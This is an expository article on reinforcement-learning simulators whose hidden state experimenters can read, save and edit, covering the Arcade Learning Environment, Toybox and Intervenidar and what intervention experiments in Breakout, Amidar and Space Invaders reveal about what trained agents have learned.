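# Simulators whose hidden state can be set by the experimenter, and what they show about artificial agents

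## What it means to set a simulator's hidden state

In research on artificial agents, a simulator is a program that models a world, such as a maze, a video game, a robot's workbench or a street with traffic. The program holds a set of variables, such as the positions, speeds and masses of objects, and updates them over time. These variables are the simulator's latent, or hidden, state. They determine what happens next, whether or not the agent can see them. Most simulators let a researcher place an agent inside and record what it does. Fewer also let the researcher read the latent state, change parts of it, and save all of it to restore later. Researchers have built such simulators from Atari games, robot arms, psychological laboratory tasks, text games and driving scenes. They use them to find out what an agent has learned, which its score often doesn't show.

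### Reinforcement learning in outline

Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the agent receives a reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) models this in the standard way, as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

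An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to collect more reward. The goal is usually to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). Because γ is between 0 and 1, a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives. An episode is one run from the starting state to a natural end, such as the loss of the last life in a game.

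In textbook formulas, the policy acts on the state itself. An agent that plays a video game instead acts on an observation, which a rendering step computes from the latent state. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes the steps for games on a screen. The program holds a game state, a function F turns that state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into a score for each possible action, and those scores determine which action the agent takes. Rendering can lose information. For example, a single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so designers of Atari agents commonly feed the network the last few frames together.

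The standard software follows the same division. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used common interface between environments and learning algorithms. Its central commands are reset, which starts an episode, and step, which takes an action and returns the next observation and reward. Everything else stays behind the interface, and the Farama Foundation's reference page for it, *Env*, refers to "arbitrary behind-the-scenes dynamics".

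### What watching cannot settle

If two explanations of an agent's behaviour predict the same action in every state the agent reaches, no number of recordings of its play can favour one over the other, because each recording is equally likely under both. Researchers who only observe an agent are in this position more often than they may notice.

In an invented example, an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. It starts every episode in cell 5 and can step left or right. A green tile is in cell 9, as it was in every training episode, and reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. After training, the agent always reaches the tile in four steps. One observer concludes that it has learned to walk to the tile, and another that it has learned to walk right. Both predict the path 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, so a thousand more runs would not show which conclusion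 is correct.

Now the experimenter moves the tile to cell 1 and changes nothing else. "Walk to the tile" predicts that the agent takes four steps to the left, while "walk right" predicts that it ends up against the right-hand wall, so a single run distinguishes them. Moving the tile is an intervention, meaning that the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it was.

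Moving the tile from cell 9 to cell 1 changes its side but keeps it four steps from the start. Moving it to cell 2, three steps from the start, would change both its side and its distance. With γ at 0.9, the reward is worth 0.729 from the starting cell when the tile is in cell 9 or cell 1, and 0.81 when it is in cell 2. Distance also affects the behavior of an agent with short sight, which heads for the tile when it is within three cells and otherwise walks right. This third rule also reproduces every training run. If the experimenter tests only cell 2, the agent turns left and wrongly appears to seek the tile at any distance. If the experimenter tests only cell 1, it walks right and wrongly appears to ignore the tile. Both placements are needed to reveal the short sight. This kind of intervention rules out explanations, but the remaining ones may include one that nobody has thought of yet.

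### States an agent reaches, could reach, and cannot reach

Why not simply push the agent into unfamiliar places, without editing anything? Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a vocabulary that answers this. They sort the states of a simulator by how an agent could come to be in them. On-policy states are those the agent meets by following its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach from the same start, though this agent's policy does not. Unreachable states are valid states of the simulator that no policy can reach from the start. (In the formal version a state counts as reached only if its probability exceeds some small threshold.)

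In the corridor, a state consists of the agent's cell and the tile's cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 states. The agent's normal run covers five of them. Four more, with the agent in cells 1 to 4 and the tile still in cell 9, are off-policy. The remaining 72, with the tile anywhere else, are unreachable because no sequence of steps moves the tile. All three rules (walk to the tile, walk right, and the short-sighted mixture) agree on all nine reachable states. If an experimenter shoved the agent into cell 3, or let a human steer it there, it would walk right under any of the rules, so the experimenter has to set an unreachable state to tell them apart.

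Witty and colleagues count a state as valid only if the simulator's transition rule is defined for it, which includes the tile in cell 1 but excludes a screen of random coloured dots. They give the example of a grid where an agent can move only right, either straight or diagonally up or down. An agent that starts in the middle of the left side can never reach the upper left corner, but it could reach the goal from there, so it is fair to ask what it would do in that corner.

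Witty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization: repetition is good performance in on-policy states, interpolation in off-policy states, and extrapolation in unreachable states. They remark that a large body of work implicitly tests only repetition, the weakest of the three. An experimenter can produce off-policy states without access to the simulator's internals, by making the agent take some random actions or by having it take over a game half played by a human or a different agent. Witty and colleagues see two weaknesses in these methods. An evaluator without the training records cannot tell whether the agent passed through such a state while exploring, so a good result may come from memory. A state from another player's game also differs from familiar ones in many respects at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused the agent to fail. Unreachable states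 are new to the agent by construction, and an experimenter who makes one by editing can change a single component.

An edit that exposes the "walk right" rule in the corridor shows which of several equally rewarded rules the training produced. It does not show that the training failed at its own objective, since "walk right" earns the full reward in training and nothing there would correct it. One can fairly object that the agent was never trained to handle a state it could not have met, but the result still matters to anyone who means to use the agent where the tile may be elsewhere. Witty and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to choose edits that match the variation they expect where the agent will be used. Their own edits to the maze game Amidar were small by design.

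### Kinds of edit

An experimenter can intervene at different points of the chain from latent state to action, and the results mean different things.

A state edit changes the latent state but not the rules of the environment. Moving the tile and removing it are both state edits. Witty and colleagues distinguish "parameterized" edits like the first, which vary a value of an existing entity, from "existential" edits like the second, which add or remove an entity.

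A rule edit changes how the state develops over time. The experimenter might make the tile slide one cell away at every second step, or swap the effects of the two movement buttons. Such an edit may change which policy is best, even in familiar states, whereas after a state edit the agent can return to states it knows, where its old policy still works. Poor play after a rule edit may only mean that the agent has not yet had the chance to learn the new game, so Witty and colleagues classify such changes as transfer learning, the study of how far earlier training helps with a new task.

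An observation edit changes the image or text that the agent receives and leaves the latent state alone. In the corridor, the experimenter paints a second green patch over cell 1 in the picture while the real tile stays in cell 9. If the agent turns left, the green pixels on the left must have contributed. But the picture now shows two tiles, and the rendering function never draws two. Atrey and colleagues object that pixel edits give the image a second cause besides the game state, so the image may be one that no game state would produce, and the network's response to it may not be meaningful. When the experimenter edits the game state instead, the program draws the new picture by its ordinary procedure. That is a strong argument for state edits wherever they are possible, but observation edits are still useful. A robot's camera can get dirty, and an experimenter who wants to know how dirt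 affects the robot has to smear the image.

An experimenter may overwrite a variable that the simulator's rules don't use, in which case the edit has little lasting effect. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), who rewrote a set of Atari games for experiments as *Toybox*, describe an example from Amidar, in which enemies patrol a maze. They watched the original game and concluded that the enemies move in fixed loops, probably read from a lookup table of positions. If an experimenter moves such an enemy next to the player, at the next step it "teleports" to the next position in the table. To keep an enemy in the player's way for longer than a moment, the experimenter must first change the rule so that the enemy's next position depends on its current one.

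Atrey and colleagues add a second way to classify edits, by whether they change the pixels, the game state and the relevant "semantic concepts", meaning human-level notions such as a tunnel through a wall of bricks. A distortion, such as the noise that researchers add to images to fool a classifier, changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving edit changes the pixels and the game state but not the concept of interest, as when an experimenter reflects a scene across its line of symmetry. A fat-hand edit, a term they take from the literature on causal modelling, also alters something relevant that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position.

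The last two labels depend on the concept being studied. Moving the tile from cell 9 to cell 1 reflects it about the starting cell and preserves its distance from the agent. Moving it to cell 2 changes both the side and the distance, so it is a fat-hand edit in a study of which side the agent prefers. It is also a fat-hand edit in a study of how distance affects the agent, where the clean edit is to move the tile to cell 8. No simulator can certify an edit as clean, because that depends on the experimenter's question. Atrey and colleagues used edits of this sort to check what researchers had inferred from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a network's output.

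### The Arcade Learning Environment as a black box

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the platform around which much of this thinking developed. The platform, known as ALE, is an interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. An emulator named Stella runs the original game programs. The agent receives the screen image and sends joystick moves, and its reward is the change in the game's score. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and Machado and colleagues note that these bytes and the joystick inputs are enough to infer the emulator's next state, so a game's hidden state is tiny and in principle open to inspection.

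The source code of the Atari games is not available, and for years experimenters had no ready way to change a game's hidden state. Tosch and colleagues complain that experimenters could systematically alter little about any one game beyond the image sent to the agent, the agent's actions and the reward. They therefore could not test popular claims, such as the claim that agents learn to dig tunnels in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball.

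The corridor's problem also arose in practice, in ALE. Its games were fully deterministic and always started in the same state, so a high score had two possible explanations. The agent might be responding to the screen, or it might have memorized a good sequence of button presses, and the two look alike on an ordinary run. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as a remedy. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation of the current ALE, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame, whatever the agent has chosen. The designers chose the highest probability at which human play-testers noticed no lag. The repeated actions soon put a memorized sequence out of step with the game, while an agent that reacts to the screen can recover. Sticky actions work well for distinguishing these two explanations, but they would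 not resolve the corridor's problem, because they change only the agent's actions and can only bring it into states that some sequence of button presses would reach.

### Degrees of access

There are several degrees of access between a simulator that a researcher can only watch and one that is fully open, and ALE's interface shows most of them.

Choosing a random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events, gives the experimenter the least control. The Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface*, the guide for programmers who connect an agent to ALE, gives the example of setting the seed to 123 before the game loads. Reusing a seed reproduces the same chance events, which helps in repeating an experiment, but it does not let the experimenter choose a particular situation. The experimenter can try seeds until a useful start turns up, but this would never work in the corridor,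 because the tile's position there does not depend on chance.

The experimenter can also set parameters when an episode begins. Gymnasium's reset command accepts a set of options, and each environment's designer decides what they cover. ALE added something similar in version 0.6, which gave access to the game modes and difficulty switches that the console's programmers had built in. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare describes a mode in which the bricks appear only briefly when the player hits them, and he suggests training an agent on one mode and testing it on the others. Freeway alone has eight modes. These modes add variety, but the experimenter can only choose from each game's fixed list, and ALE returns an error for any other mode.

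Reading the hidden state, unlike setting it, changes nothing in the simulated world. By itself, it only improves what a researcher can observe. The interface file of ALE 0.6.0, reproduced in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, has a function that returns the contents of the console's memory. Gymnasium's step command also returns a field of diagnostic information, which the Farama Foundation says may include variables hidden from the observation. A researcher can use these readings to log exactly where an agent spent its time or to confirm that an edit took effect.

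The corridor experiment would require changing the hidden state mid-episode if the tile had to move while the agent was already walking. The interface of ALE 0.6.0 lists no function for this. Toybox lets the experimenter pause a game at any moment, export its state, modify it, and resume from the modified version. The original Atari games have since become easier to modify too. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* documents a script that lets a person pause a game and type a new value into a chosen position in its memory.

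Saving and restoring means storing the complete state of a simulator and later continuing from exactly that point. ALE could do this long before anyone could conveniently edit its games, so each degree does not necessarily include the ones below it. With a saved state, an experimenter can try ten different actions from one moment and compare what follows. However, this procedure yields only states that arise through play, so the experimenter cannot reach the corridor's 72 unreachable states without being able to write states as well as save them.

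The last degree is control over the chance events that follow a restored state. ALE 0.6.0 has two functions for copying a state, and only one of them includes the state of the random-number generator. Repeated continuations from a copy made without it can turn out differently when actions are sticky. The comments in Docs.rs recommend this kind of copy for planning, where an agent should not benefit from knowing the chance events in advance. When the generator's state is copied too, every continuation has the same chance events. The choice matters when an experimenter compares an edited run with an unedited one. At a repeat probability of 0.25, an agent that chose a new action at every frame would get through ten frames without a forced repeat only about 6 percent of the time, so two runs from the same saved state would usually diverge even without an edit. With the chance events held fixed,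 the experimenter can attribute a difference between the two runs to the edit.

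## Toybox: Atari games rewritten so that their state can be edited

An experimenter who reads the memory of an emulated Atari game gets 128 unlabeled numbers and has to work out which of them, if any, is the ball's horizontal position. Tosch and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting three games from scratch, with every variable named. Their collection, Toybox, contains Breakout (a paddle game), Amidar (a maze game) and Space Invaders (a shooting game). Toybox can replace ALE behind Gym, the forerunner of the Gymnasium interface, so an agent that can train on one can train on the other. Tosch and colleagues also wanted the games to run at least as fast as the emulator, and they wanted researchers to be able to change a wall of bricks or a maze without knowing Rust, the language the games are written in.

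### How Toybox stores a game

Each game keeps its variables in two structures. Config holds what the program normally sets once, at the start of an episode, and State holds what may change from one frame to the next. According to *Developing New Games*, Toybox's guide for programmers adding a game, a value that changes during play appears in both, with its initial value in Config and its current value in State. The program uses Config whenever it restarts the game, so an edit to State lasts at most until the episode ends, while an edit to Config affects every episode that follows.

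Toybox exports the game's state as JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, so an experimenter can edit the state by changing a number or deleting an entry in the text, which the program then reads back in. The program reports an error if the text doesn't fit the required structure, but it checks only the form of the data, so the experimenter must make sure that, for example, the ball isn't inside a brick.

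Tosch and colleagues print the code for an Amidar test in which the enemies chase the player. The script exports Config, replaces its list of enemies with an empty list, and adds five new enemies. Each has a starting position, an initial heading to the right, an empty field named player_seen, and the label EnemyTargetPlayer, which selects its movement rule. The script then writes the altered Config back and resets the environment so that the next episode begins with the new enemies. The trained agent plays as in an ordinary evaluation, receiving an image and picking an action at each step until it dies or reaches a step limit. The script is set to run 30 trials and logs the game after every step.

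The experimenter has changed only some text, but this is a rule edit because the new enemies move by a different rule from the old ones. The edit takes little work because Toybox already includes several movement rules, and a field in Config selects which one to use. A rule that Toybox doesn't include would need new Rust code.

### Speed

Tosch and colleagues measured the speed of both versions on a laptop, in 30 trials of 10,000 steps. The table shows speeds in thousands of frames per second, first for the game alone and then for the game run through Gym, the interface agents usually train with.

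| Game | ALE alone | Toybox alone | ALE through Gym | Toybox through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Gym slows both versions by about 95 percent, which removes most of Toybox's speed advantage in practice. Without Gym, Toybox's Breakout runs more than four times as fast as ALE's, but through Gym it runs only about twice as fast. On that laptop, 50 million frames of Breakout through Gym would take about 1.9 hours instead of 4.1, not counting the time the network needs to learn from them.

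### Is it still the same game?

To check the rewritten games, Tosch and colleagues played the same sequence of actions in both versions and compared the frames. They did not accept these comparisons as a measure of fidelity, because they could not expect an exact match. They had no source code and few written specifications, some of them wrong (Atari's manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist), and it is very hard to infer a complicated program from its output. Some differences between frames also mean little. The Atari console can draw only some of its moving objects in each frame, so a screenshot of the original Amidar may lack an enemy that Toybox shows.

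In their 2018 workshop paper on Toybox, Tosch and colleagues aimed to make games that people could not tell from the originals. By 2019 they no longer thought human judgement was enough. People solve problems in ways that trained agents can't yet match, and neural networks cope with visual noise that confuses people, so a difference between a Toybox game and the original may affect only one of them. They asked Atari enthusiasts for feedback, but they tuned the games until trained agents scored about as well in Toybox as in the originals.

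For this comparison, they trained agents with three standard algorithms, a2c, acktr and ppo2, for 50 million steps each. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds, which gave 30 agents per game, and each agent then played 30 evaluation games. They ranked the agents by average score and checked whether the algorithms fell into a similar order in ALE and in Toybox. They judged the scores sufficiently similar and the rankings roughly equivalent.

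This evidence is weakest for Space Invaders. Toybox has only the first level, while the original has further levels that vary considerably, and ALE had no way to detect a change of level. The authors let the agents play on in both versions and concede that the scores are not comparable, so the comparison rests on how the algorithms rank. Three algorithms can be ranked in only six ways, so if every ranking were equally likely, two unrelated games would produce the same one about one time in six.

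Where the scores match, the two versions are about equally hard for these algorithms to learn, but an agent could still learn different behavior in each. A more direct test would be to train agents in ALE and then run them in Toybox without further training.

### Breakout: launch angles and single bricks

Tosch and colleagues ran their first behavioural tests on two Breakout agents trained with ppo2, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. A player wins Breakout by clearing two identical walls, worth 432 points each. The first agent averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86. The second averaged 777, about 90 percent of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 154.

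The Toybox experiments tested three requirements for a competent player, based on common beliefs about such agents. The player should quickly hit a brick that stands alone, return a ball launched at any angle, and quickly open a tunnel through the wall. In each condition, an agent had 30 attempts, each with one life, one wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

For the second requirement, they changed the ball's launch angle in steps of 5 degrees, for 72 launches around the full circle. The agents coped with most of them, including angles that never occurred at the start of a training game. No agent can score from a horizontal launch, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. From every other angle, the agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the wall at least once in 30 attempts. It had more trouble with vertical launches, where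 it sometimes hit the ball with the exact centre of the paddle each time and kept it going straight up and down in the middle of the screen without making progress.

The Toybox paper interprets the overall result as evidence of robustness. But the test is milder than it looks, because the unfamiliar angle lasts only until the agent first returns the ball. After that, the ball's angle comes from the agent's own play, so the agent is back in a familiar situation.

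The agents did less well on the single-brick test. For each position in the wall, Tosch and colleagues set up a board with only that brick left. The median time to hit it ranged from about 20 steps for the easiest positions to about 400 for the hardest. The researchers had expected some symmetry between the left and right sides, but found none. The agent with more training hit many more of the bricks quickly, but took just as long as the other agent on its slowest positions. The researchers suggest several explanations. The agents' aim may improve unevenly across the screen, perhaps because some bricks are more often the last ones left during training. The agents may have memorized a sequence of actions, or they may have learned to keep the ball in play without aiming it.

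### Do Breakout agents aim at tunnels?

A Breakout player who clears a whole column of bricks can send the ball through the gap. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, removing many bricks before it comes back down. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) announced DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Kumaran and Hassabis listed digging a tunnel at one end of the wall among the "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" that DQN had learned.

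Later work seemed to support them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded 120,000 game states from a DQN and grouped them by the activity inside the network. In one set of groups, the agent was carving a tunnel on the left side, and it stayed in these groups until the tunnel was complete. Its estimate of future reward rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used saliency maps on an agent trained with another algorithm, A3C. The far left of the wall suddenly began to affect the agent's estimate of future reward and did so for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode".

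All this evidence comes from ordinary play, so it has the same weakness as watching the agent in the corridor. An agent that always sends the ball to the left will dig a tunnel on the left. Its estimate of future reward will also rise as the tunnel nears completion, because in its experience a lot of reward soon follows. To find out whether the agent responds to tunnels or just to the left side, an experimenter has to put a tunnel somewhere else.

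For every brick in the wall, Tosch and colleagues removed the other bricks in its column and left the rest of the wall intact, so that a single hit on the remaining brick would open a tunnel. An agent that looks for tunnels should aim at that brick wherever the column is, but neither agent did. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side whatever the board looked like, and the one trained for 50 million tended to send it to the centre column. The median time to hit the remaining brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Tosch and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels wherever they can.

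In the 2019 paper, Tosch and colleagues report the same test on one ppo2 agent. It cleared a central column very quickly and took a bit longer over the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left. The other bricks all took about the same time. The second agent of 2018 also cleared the center quickly, and it had the same settings and length of training. The two may well be the same agent, so the papers should not count as independent evidence.

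The results show that these agents have no general skill of spotting a nearly finished tunnel anywhere and promptly finishing it. They may still have a habit of tunnelling in one particular place. An agent that always hits the centre column, for example, still opens a tunnel there and collects the reward. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied also dug on one side, as did the one in Kumaran and Hassabis's account. Kumaran and Hassabis may be right that the DQN learned to dig at one end of the wall, but the claim that it was far-sighted needs more support.

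Poor aim could also explain the result. An agent might respond to an unfinished tunnel but be unable to hit the brick it needs. The single-brick test suggests that aim was a limitation, since the same agents were slow to hit many bricks even when there was nothing else to hit. A cleaner experiment would use Toybox to set up two boards with the ball and paddle in the same state, one where a given brick plugs a tunnel and one where it is part of a full wall, and compare how often the next shot heads for that brick. If more shots head for it when it plugs a tunnel, the agent is responding to the tunnel, even if its aim is poor.

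Most of the test boards also could not have come from a real game. While the rest of the wall is whole, the ball can reach a column only from below, so its bricks disappear from the bottom up. Among the boards for any one column, only the one with the top brick left can arise in play. Failure on the others shows poor extrapolation, but it is little evidence about whether the agent uses the tunnels that occur in real games. The results still count against a general skill, because in the 2019 test the agent was as slow with most top-row bricks away from the centre and the upper left as it was with the rest.

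Thirty attempts per board measure how much one agent's play varies, but not how much agents differ from each other. If two agents drawn at random from the same training procedure don't seek tunnels, up to 78 percent of the agents from that procedure could still seek them, since two draws would then both miss with a probability of 0.22², or about 5 percent. With ten such agents the bound falls to 26 percent, and with thirty to about 10 percent. Agents can differ a great deal. In the fidelity check, one of the ten acktr agents for Breakout averaged below 2 points in every trial. The same agent may also change with further training. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes how a DQN's average score in Breakout can reach over 400 and then drop to around 200 after another large batch of learning.

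A single agent can still refute a universal claim. The agent that averaged 777 points, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that any agent with a high score in Breakout must have learned to seek tunnels. It can't show that tunnel-seeking agents are rare, and it has no direct bearing on agents trained with DQN or A3C. Tosch and colleagues had a narrower use in mind, acceptance testing, which checks whether one particular agent meets its requirements before anyone relies on it, so only that agent's behavior matters.

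### Amidar: why moving an enemy can do nothing

An Amidar agent that survives may have learned to avoid the enemies, or it may have learned where they will be at each moment. Moving an enemy somewhere unexpected could distinguish the two, but the original enemies appear to follow a lookup table. If so, the program takes an enemy's next position from the next table entry, regardless of where the enemy is now, so overwriting its position has no lasting effect. Changing its place in the table only moves it to another point on the same loop. A displaced enemy can remain a threat off that loop only if the experimenter also changes its movement rule.

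Tosch and colleagues therefore tested an agent under four movement rules. The first was the lookup table, which the agent had faced in training. Under the second, enemies keep a diagonal heading and reverse direction at the edges of the board, which is how people believe they move in the original game. Under the third, they turn at random at each junction. Under the fourth, they wander at random until the player is in their line of sight, and then give chase. Tosch and colleagues also started the enemies either far from the player, as usual, or close by, which they call "ganging up", and either allowed or disabled the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. This makes 16 conditions, all run on a single agent trained with A2C.

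With the usual starting positions, the agent made easy progress early in the game under every rule, because the enemies start far away and need time to close in. Disabling the jump made little difference. The agent also did surprisingly well when the enemies were placed next to it, which it managed by using up its jumps at the very beginning. Without the jump button, it died quickly from these positions under every rule except the lookup table, as one would expect if the enemies go straight back to their routes under that rule.

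The paper concludes that the agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. That may be right, but the test doesn't show that any player could have survived when cornered without a jump. Putting a skilled human, or an agent trained on the chasing enemies, in the same position would show how much of the failure is due to this agent. The agent may have jumped early because enemies were close, or it may jump early in every game. Comparing when it jumps in the ordinary condition could distinguish the two. The paper does rank 30 agents under each of the four rules with the usual starting positions, but the ganging-up result comes from only one agent. Witty and colleagues studied Amidar agents more closely with their own editable version of the game, Intervenidar.

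### Space Invaders: removing the shields

In Space Invaders, the player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens, which shoot back. Three shields offer cover. Tosch and colleagues removed two shields at a time to see whether the agent would spend more time under the one that remained. For comparison, they ran the agent with all three shields and with none. They read the ship's position from the game's state because they could not tell from the score where the agent went. Its preferred positions appeared to stay the same in every condition.

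Greydanus and colleagues had inferred from saliency maps that half-trained Space Invaders agents focus on the shield in front of the ship, which helps them stay alive. The two findings do not contradict each other, since the agents and the training differ. But the shield test shows why a cue that affects a network's output need not change what the agent does. An agent that picks actions at random can do fairly well in the version of the game used for the test, and the paper reporting it calls that version fairly uninteresting for this reason. If the shields are hardly needed, an agent loses nothing by ignoring them, so its indifference is little evidence of whether it could learn to take cover. A harder version, in which unprotected ships rarely survive, would give the agent a reason to use them.

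### What has become of Toybox

*The Reinforcement Learning Toybox* documents an early release that contained only Breakout, and says that the tests and more games would follow once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted the work. The developers have since released all three games and some sample tests. The Rust code is collected separately in *toybox-rs*, which also includes a configurable grid world. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test saliency maps.

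Toybox no longer seems to be actively maintained. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last change to the main repository to 1 April 2022 and counts 35 open issues, although the owners have not formally archived it. According to the README, the sample tests are frozen and the code is confirmed to work only with Python 3.6 and 3.7, which Python's developers no longer support. The README also says that a draft of a paper on acceptance testing, which is not public, is available by email. The newest release of *ctoybox* on PyPI is 0.5.0, with prebuilt files only for Linux and Intel Macs. KDL, the University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory behind Toybox, still lists it on its *Software* page. Researchers can probably still run Toybox in an old Python installation, but newer rewrites such as JAXtari are now an alternative.

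## Two experiments with edited games: generalization in Amidar and the reading of saliency maps

The Toybox tests left open whether an Amidar agent that survives has learned to avoid enemies or has only learned a safe route. Witty and colleagues kept the enemies' movement rules and changed the position from which a game begins. Intervenidar, their editable version of the game, lets a user place the player and the enemies anywhere and fill in or redraw parts of the maze without touching the source code. Witty, Lee and colleagues call it "a nearly faithful replica" of the original in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the short workshop version of the study.

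The maze has 88 line segments. The player scores by walking along a segment for the first time, which fills it in, and the episode ends when one of the five enemies touches the player. As a first demonstration, the researchers filled in a single segment before the game began. Their agent earned roughly a tenth of its usual reward, even though the board was slightly closer to completion than normal and a competent agent should do about as well on it.

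The agent was a DQN with several refinements that were state of the art in 2018. It received the last four frames in greyscale, chose among five movement actions, and earned a reward of 1 whenever the score went up, however large the increase. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

### Three definitions and two error measures

Witty and colleagues ask two things of an agent that generalizes. It should play almost as well as possible, and it should be almost right about how well it is going to do. A DQN's forecasts of discounted reward make the latter testable. The forecast for taking action a in state s is q̂(s, a), and the one for the state as a whole, v̂(s), is the forecast for the action the agent would pick there. The symbols qπ(s, a) and vπ(s) stand for what the agent, following its policy π, really goes on to earn on average, and q∗(s, a) and v∗(s) for what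 a perfect player would earn. With δ and β as small tolerances, the definitions are:

- Repetition: in every on-policy state, |v̂(s) − vπ(s)| < δ and v∗(s) − vπ(s) < β.
- Interpolation: in every off-policy state and for every action, |q̂(s, a) − qπ(s, a)| < δ and q∗(s, a) − qπ(s, a) < β.
- Extrapolation: the same two inequalities as for interpolation, in every unreachable state and for every action.

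The agent therefore has to judge every action correctly when it is away from its usual path, including actions it would never choose. Because the definitions cover every state, testing a sample of states can show that an agent fails to extrapolate but can't prove that it succeeds.

The experiments use two measures. Value estimate error is v̂(s) − vπ(s), so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Total accumulated reward is the undiscounted sum of the rewards the agent collects from state s onward. If the network forecasts 20 and the agent then stands still until an enemy arrives, the value estimate error is 20 and the total accumulated reward is 0.

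Total accumulated reward replaces a comparison with a perfect player, whose score is unknown. It can rank two agents that start from the same state, because the best possible result is the same for both. A low total on its own is ambiguous, since even a perfect player might score little from that state. Value estimate error doesn't have this problem, because a good network predicts about zero in a state from which no player could earn anything.

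### Five small edits

Witty and colleagues made all their edits before play began, and each one produces a state that no player could bring about.

| Edit | What changes at the start | Why play can't produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | One to four of the five enemies, chosen at random, are missing | The game always starts with five |
| Enemy shifted | One random enemy stands 1 to 20 steps further along its path | The enemies keep to a timetable, so their formation at any moment is fixed |
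| Segment added | The maze has one new vertical segment in a random place | The original maze has no such segment |
| Segments filled | One to four segments that don't touch are already filled | The player fills segments only by walking along them |
| Random player start | The player stands on a random free tile, at least one tile away from any enemy | The player always starts in the same place |

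For comparison, they also started the agent in off-policy states. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers took nine starting points from each of 75 long recordings. In other runs, the agent took over a game from a differently trained agent, or made 10 or 20 random moves in the middle of its own game.

The agent did worst when it started in an unfamiliar place or with some segments already filled. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had walked a single segment. Episodes ended sooner and value estimates were less accurate after edits than after off-policy starts. In the ordinary game the estimates were nearly right, with small errors in both directions, but in off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high.

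Witty and colleagues stress that reward and value estimate error were strongly anti-correlated, meaning the agent overestimated more when it earned less. This is partly a result of how the two were measured. If the agent's value estimate stays the same while its reward collapses, the error must grow. The researchers also divided each error by the reward earned in the same condition, which makes the error larger where the reward is small. The agent would still have overestimated without this division.

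They also examined the activity in the network's last layer. By this measure, the states in which the agent did worst were also the furthest from anything in its training data. The network apparently represented a board with three filled segments as more than a slight variation on a familiar board.

### More training, smaller networks, random openings

Witty and colleagues found that copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions scored lower in the ordinary game than the fully trained agent but generalized slightly better. Some smaller networks also generalized better than the full-sized one, most clearly when the researchers halved the fully connected layers, which combine what the image-processing layers detect.

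The most effective change was to make the agent begin each training episode with random moves. With 50 of them, it scored almost twice as much as the baseline agent from human starts and after all five edits, and it beat the baseline in every condition. An agent that always starts with the same few steps sees very little of the game, and random moves let it start from more varied positions. They also helped in states that can't be reached through normal play, even though random moves can't produce those states in training.

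This advantage did not carry over when the rules changed. The researchers froze the image-processing layers of each agent and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a game where the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents with random openings did not do consistently well there. The paper mentions only one agent of each kind when describing these variants, so the smaller differences may be luck. The near doubling is harder to attribute to luck, since it appeared under every edit.

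### A yardstick that failed

To check whether the edited games were still playable, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each edit and tested it on that edit. If this specialist does well, the baseline agent's failure is due to the agent rather than the position. The specialists earned 94 percent of the baseline agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90 percent with a random start, 77 percent with filled segments and 74 percent with a shifted enemy, so the boards on which the baseline agent stood still were quite playable. With the shifted enemy, the agent with 50 random openings came close to the specialist's reward although it had never trained on that edit.

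With enemies removed, however, the specialist earned only 14 percent. Having fewer enemies can't have made the game harder. Intervenidar is deterministic, and its enemies follow their timetable whatever the player does, so repeating the moves that earn the baseline agent its normal reward would lead the player along the same path with fewer enemies to run into. The best possible result is therefore at least 100 percent, unless some of the reward comes from the enemies themselves.

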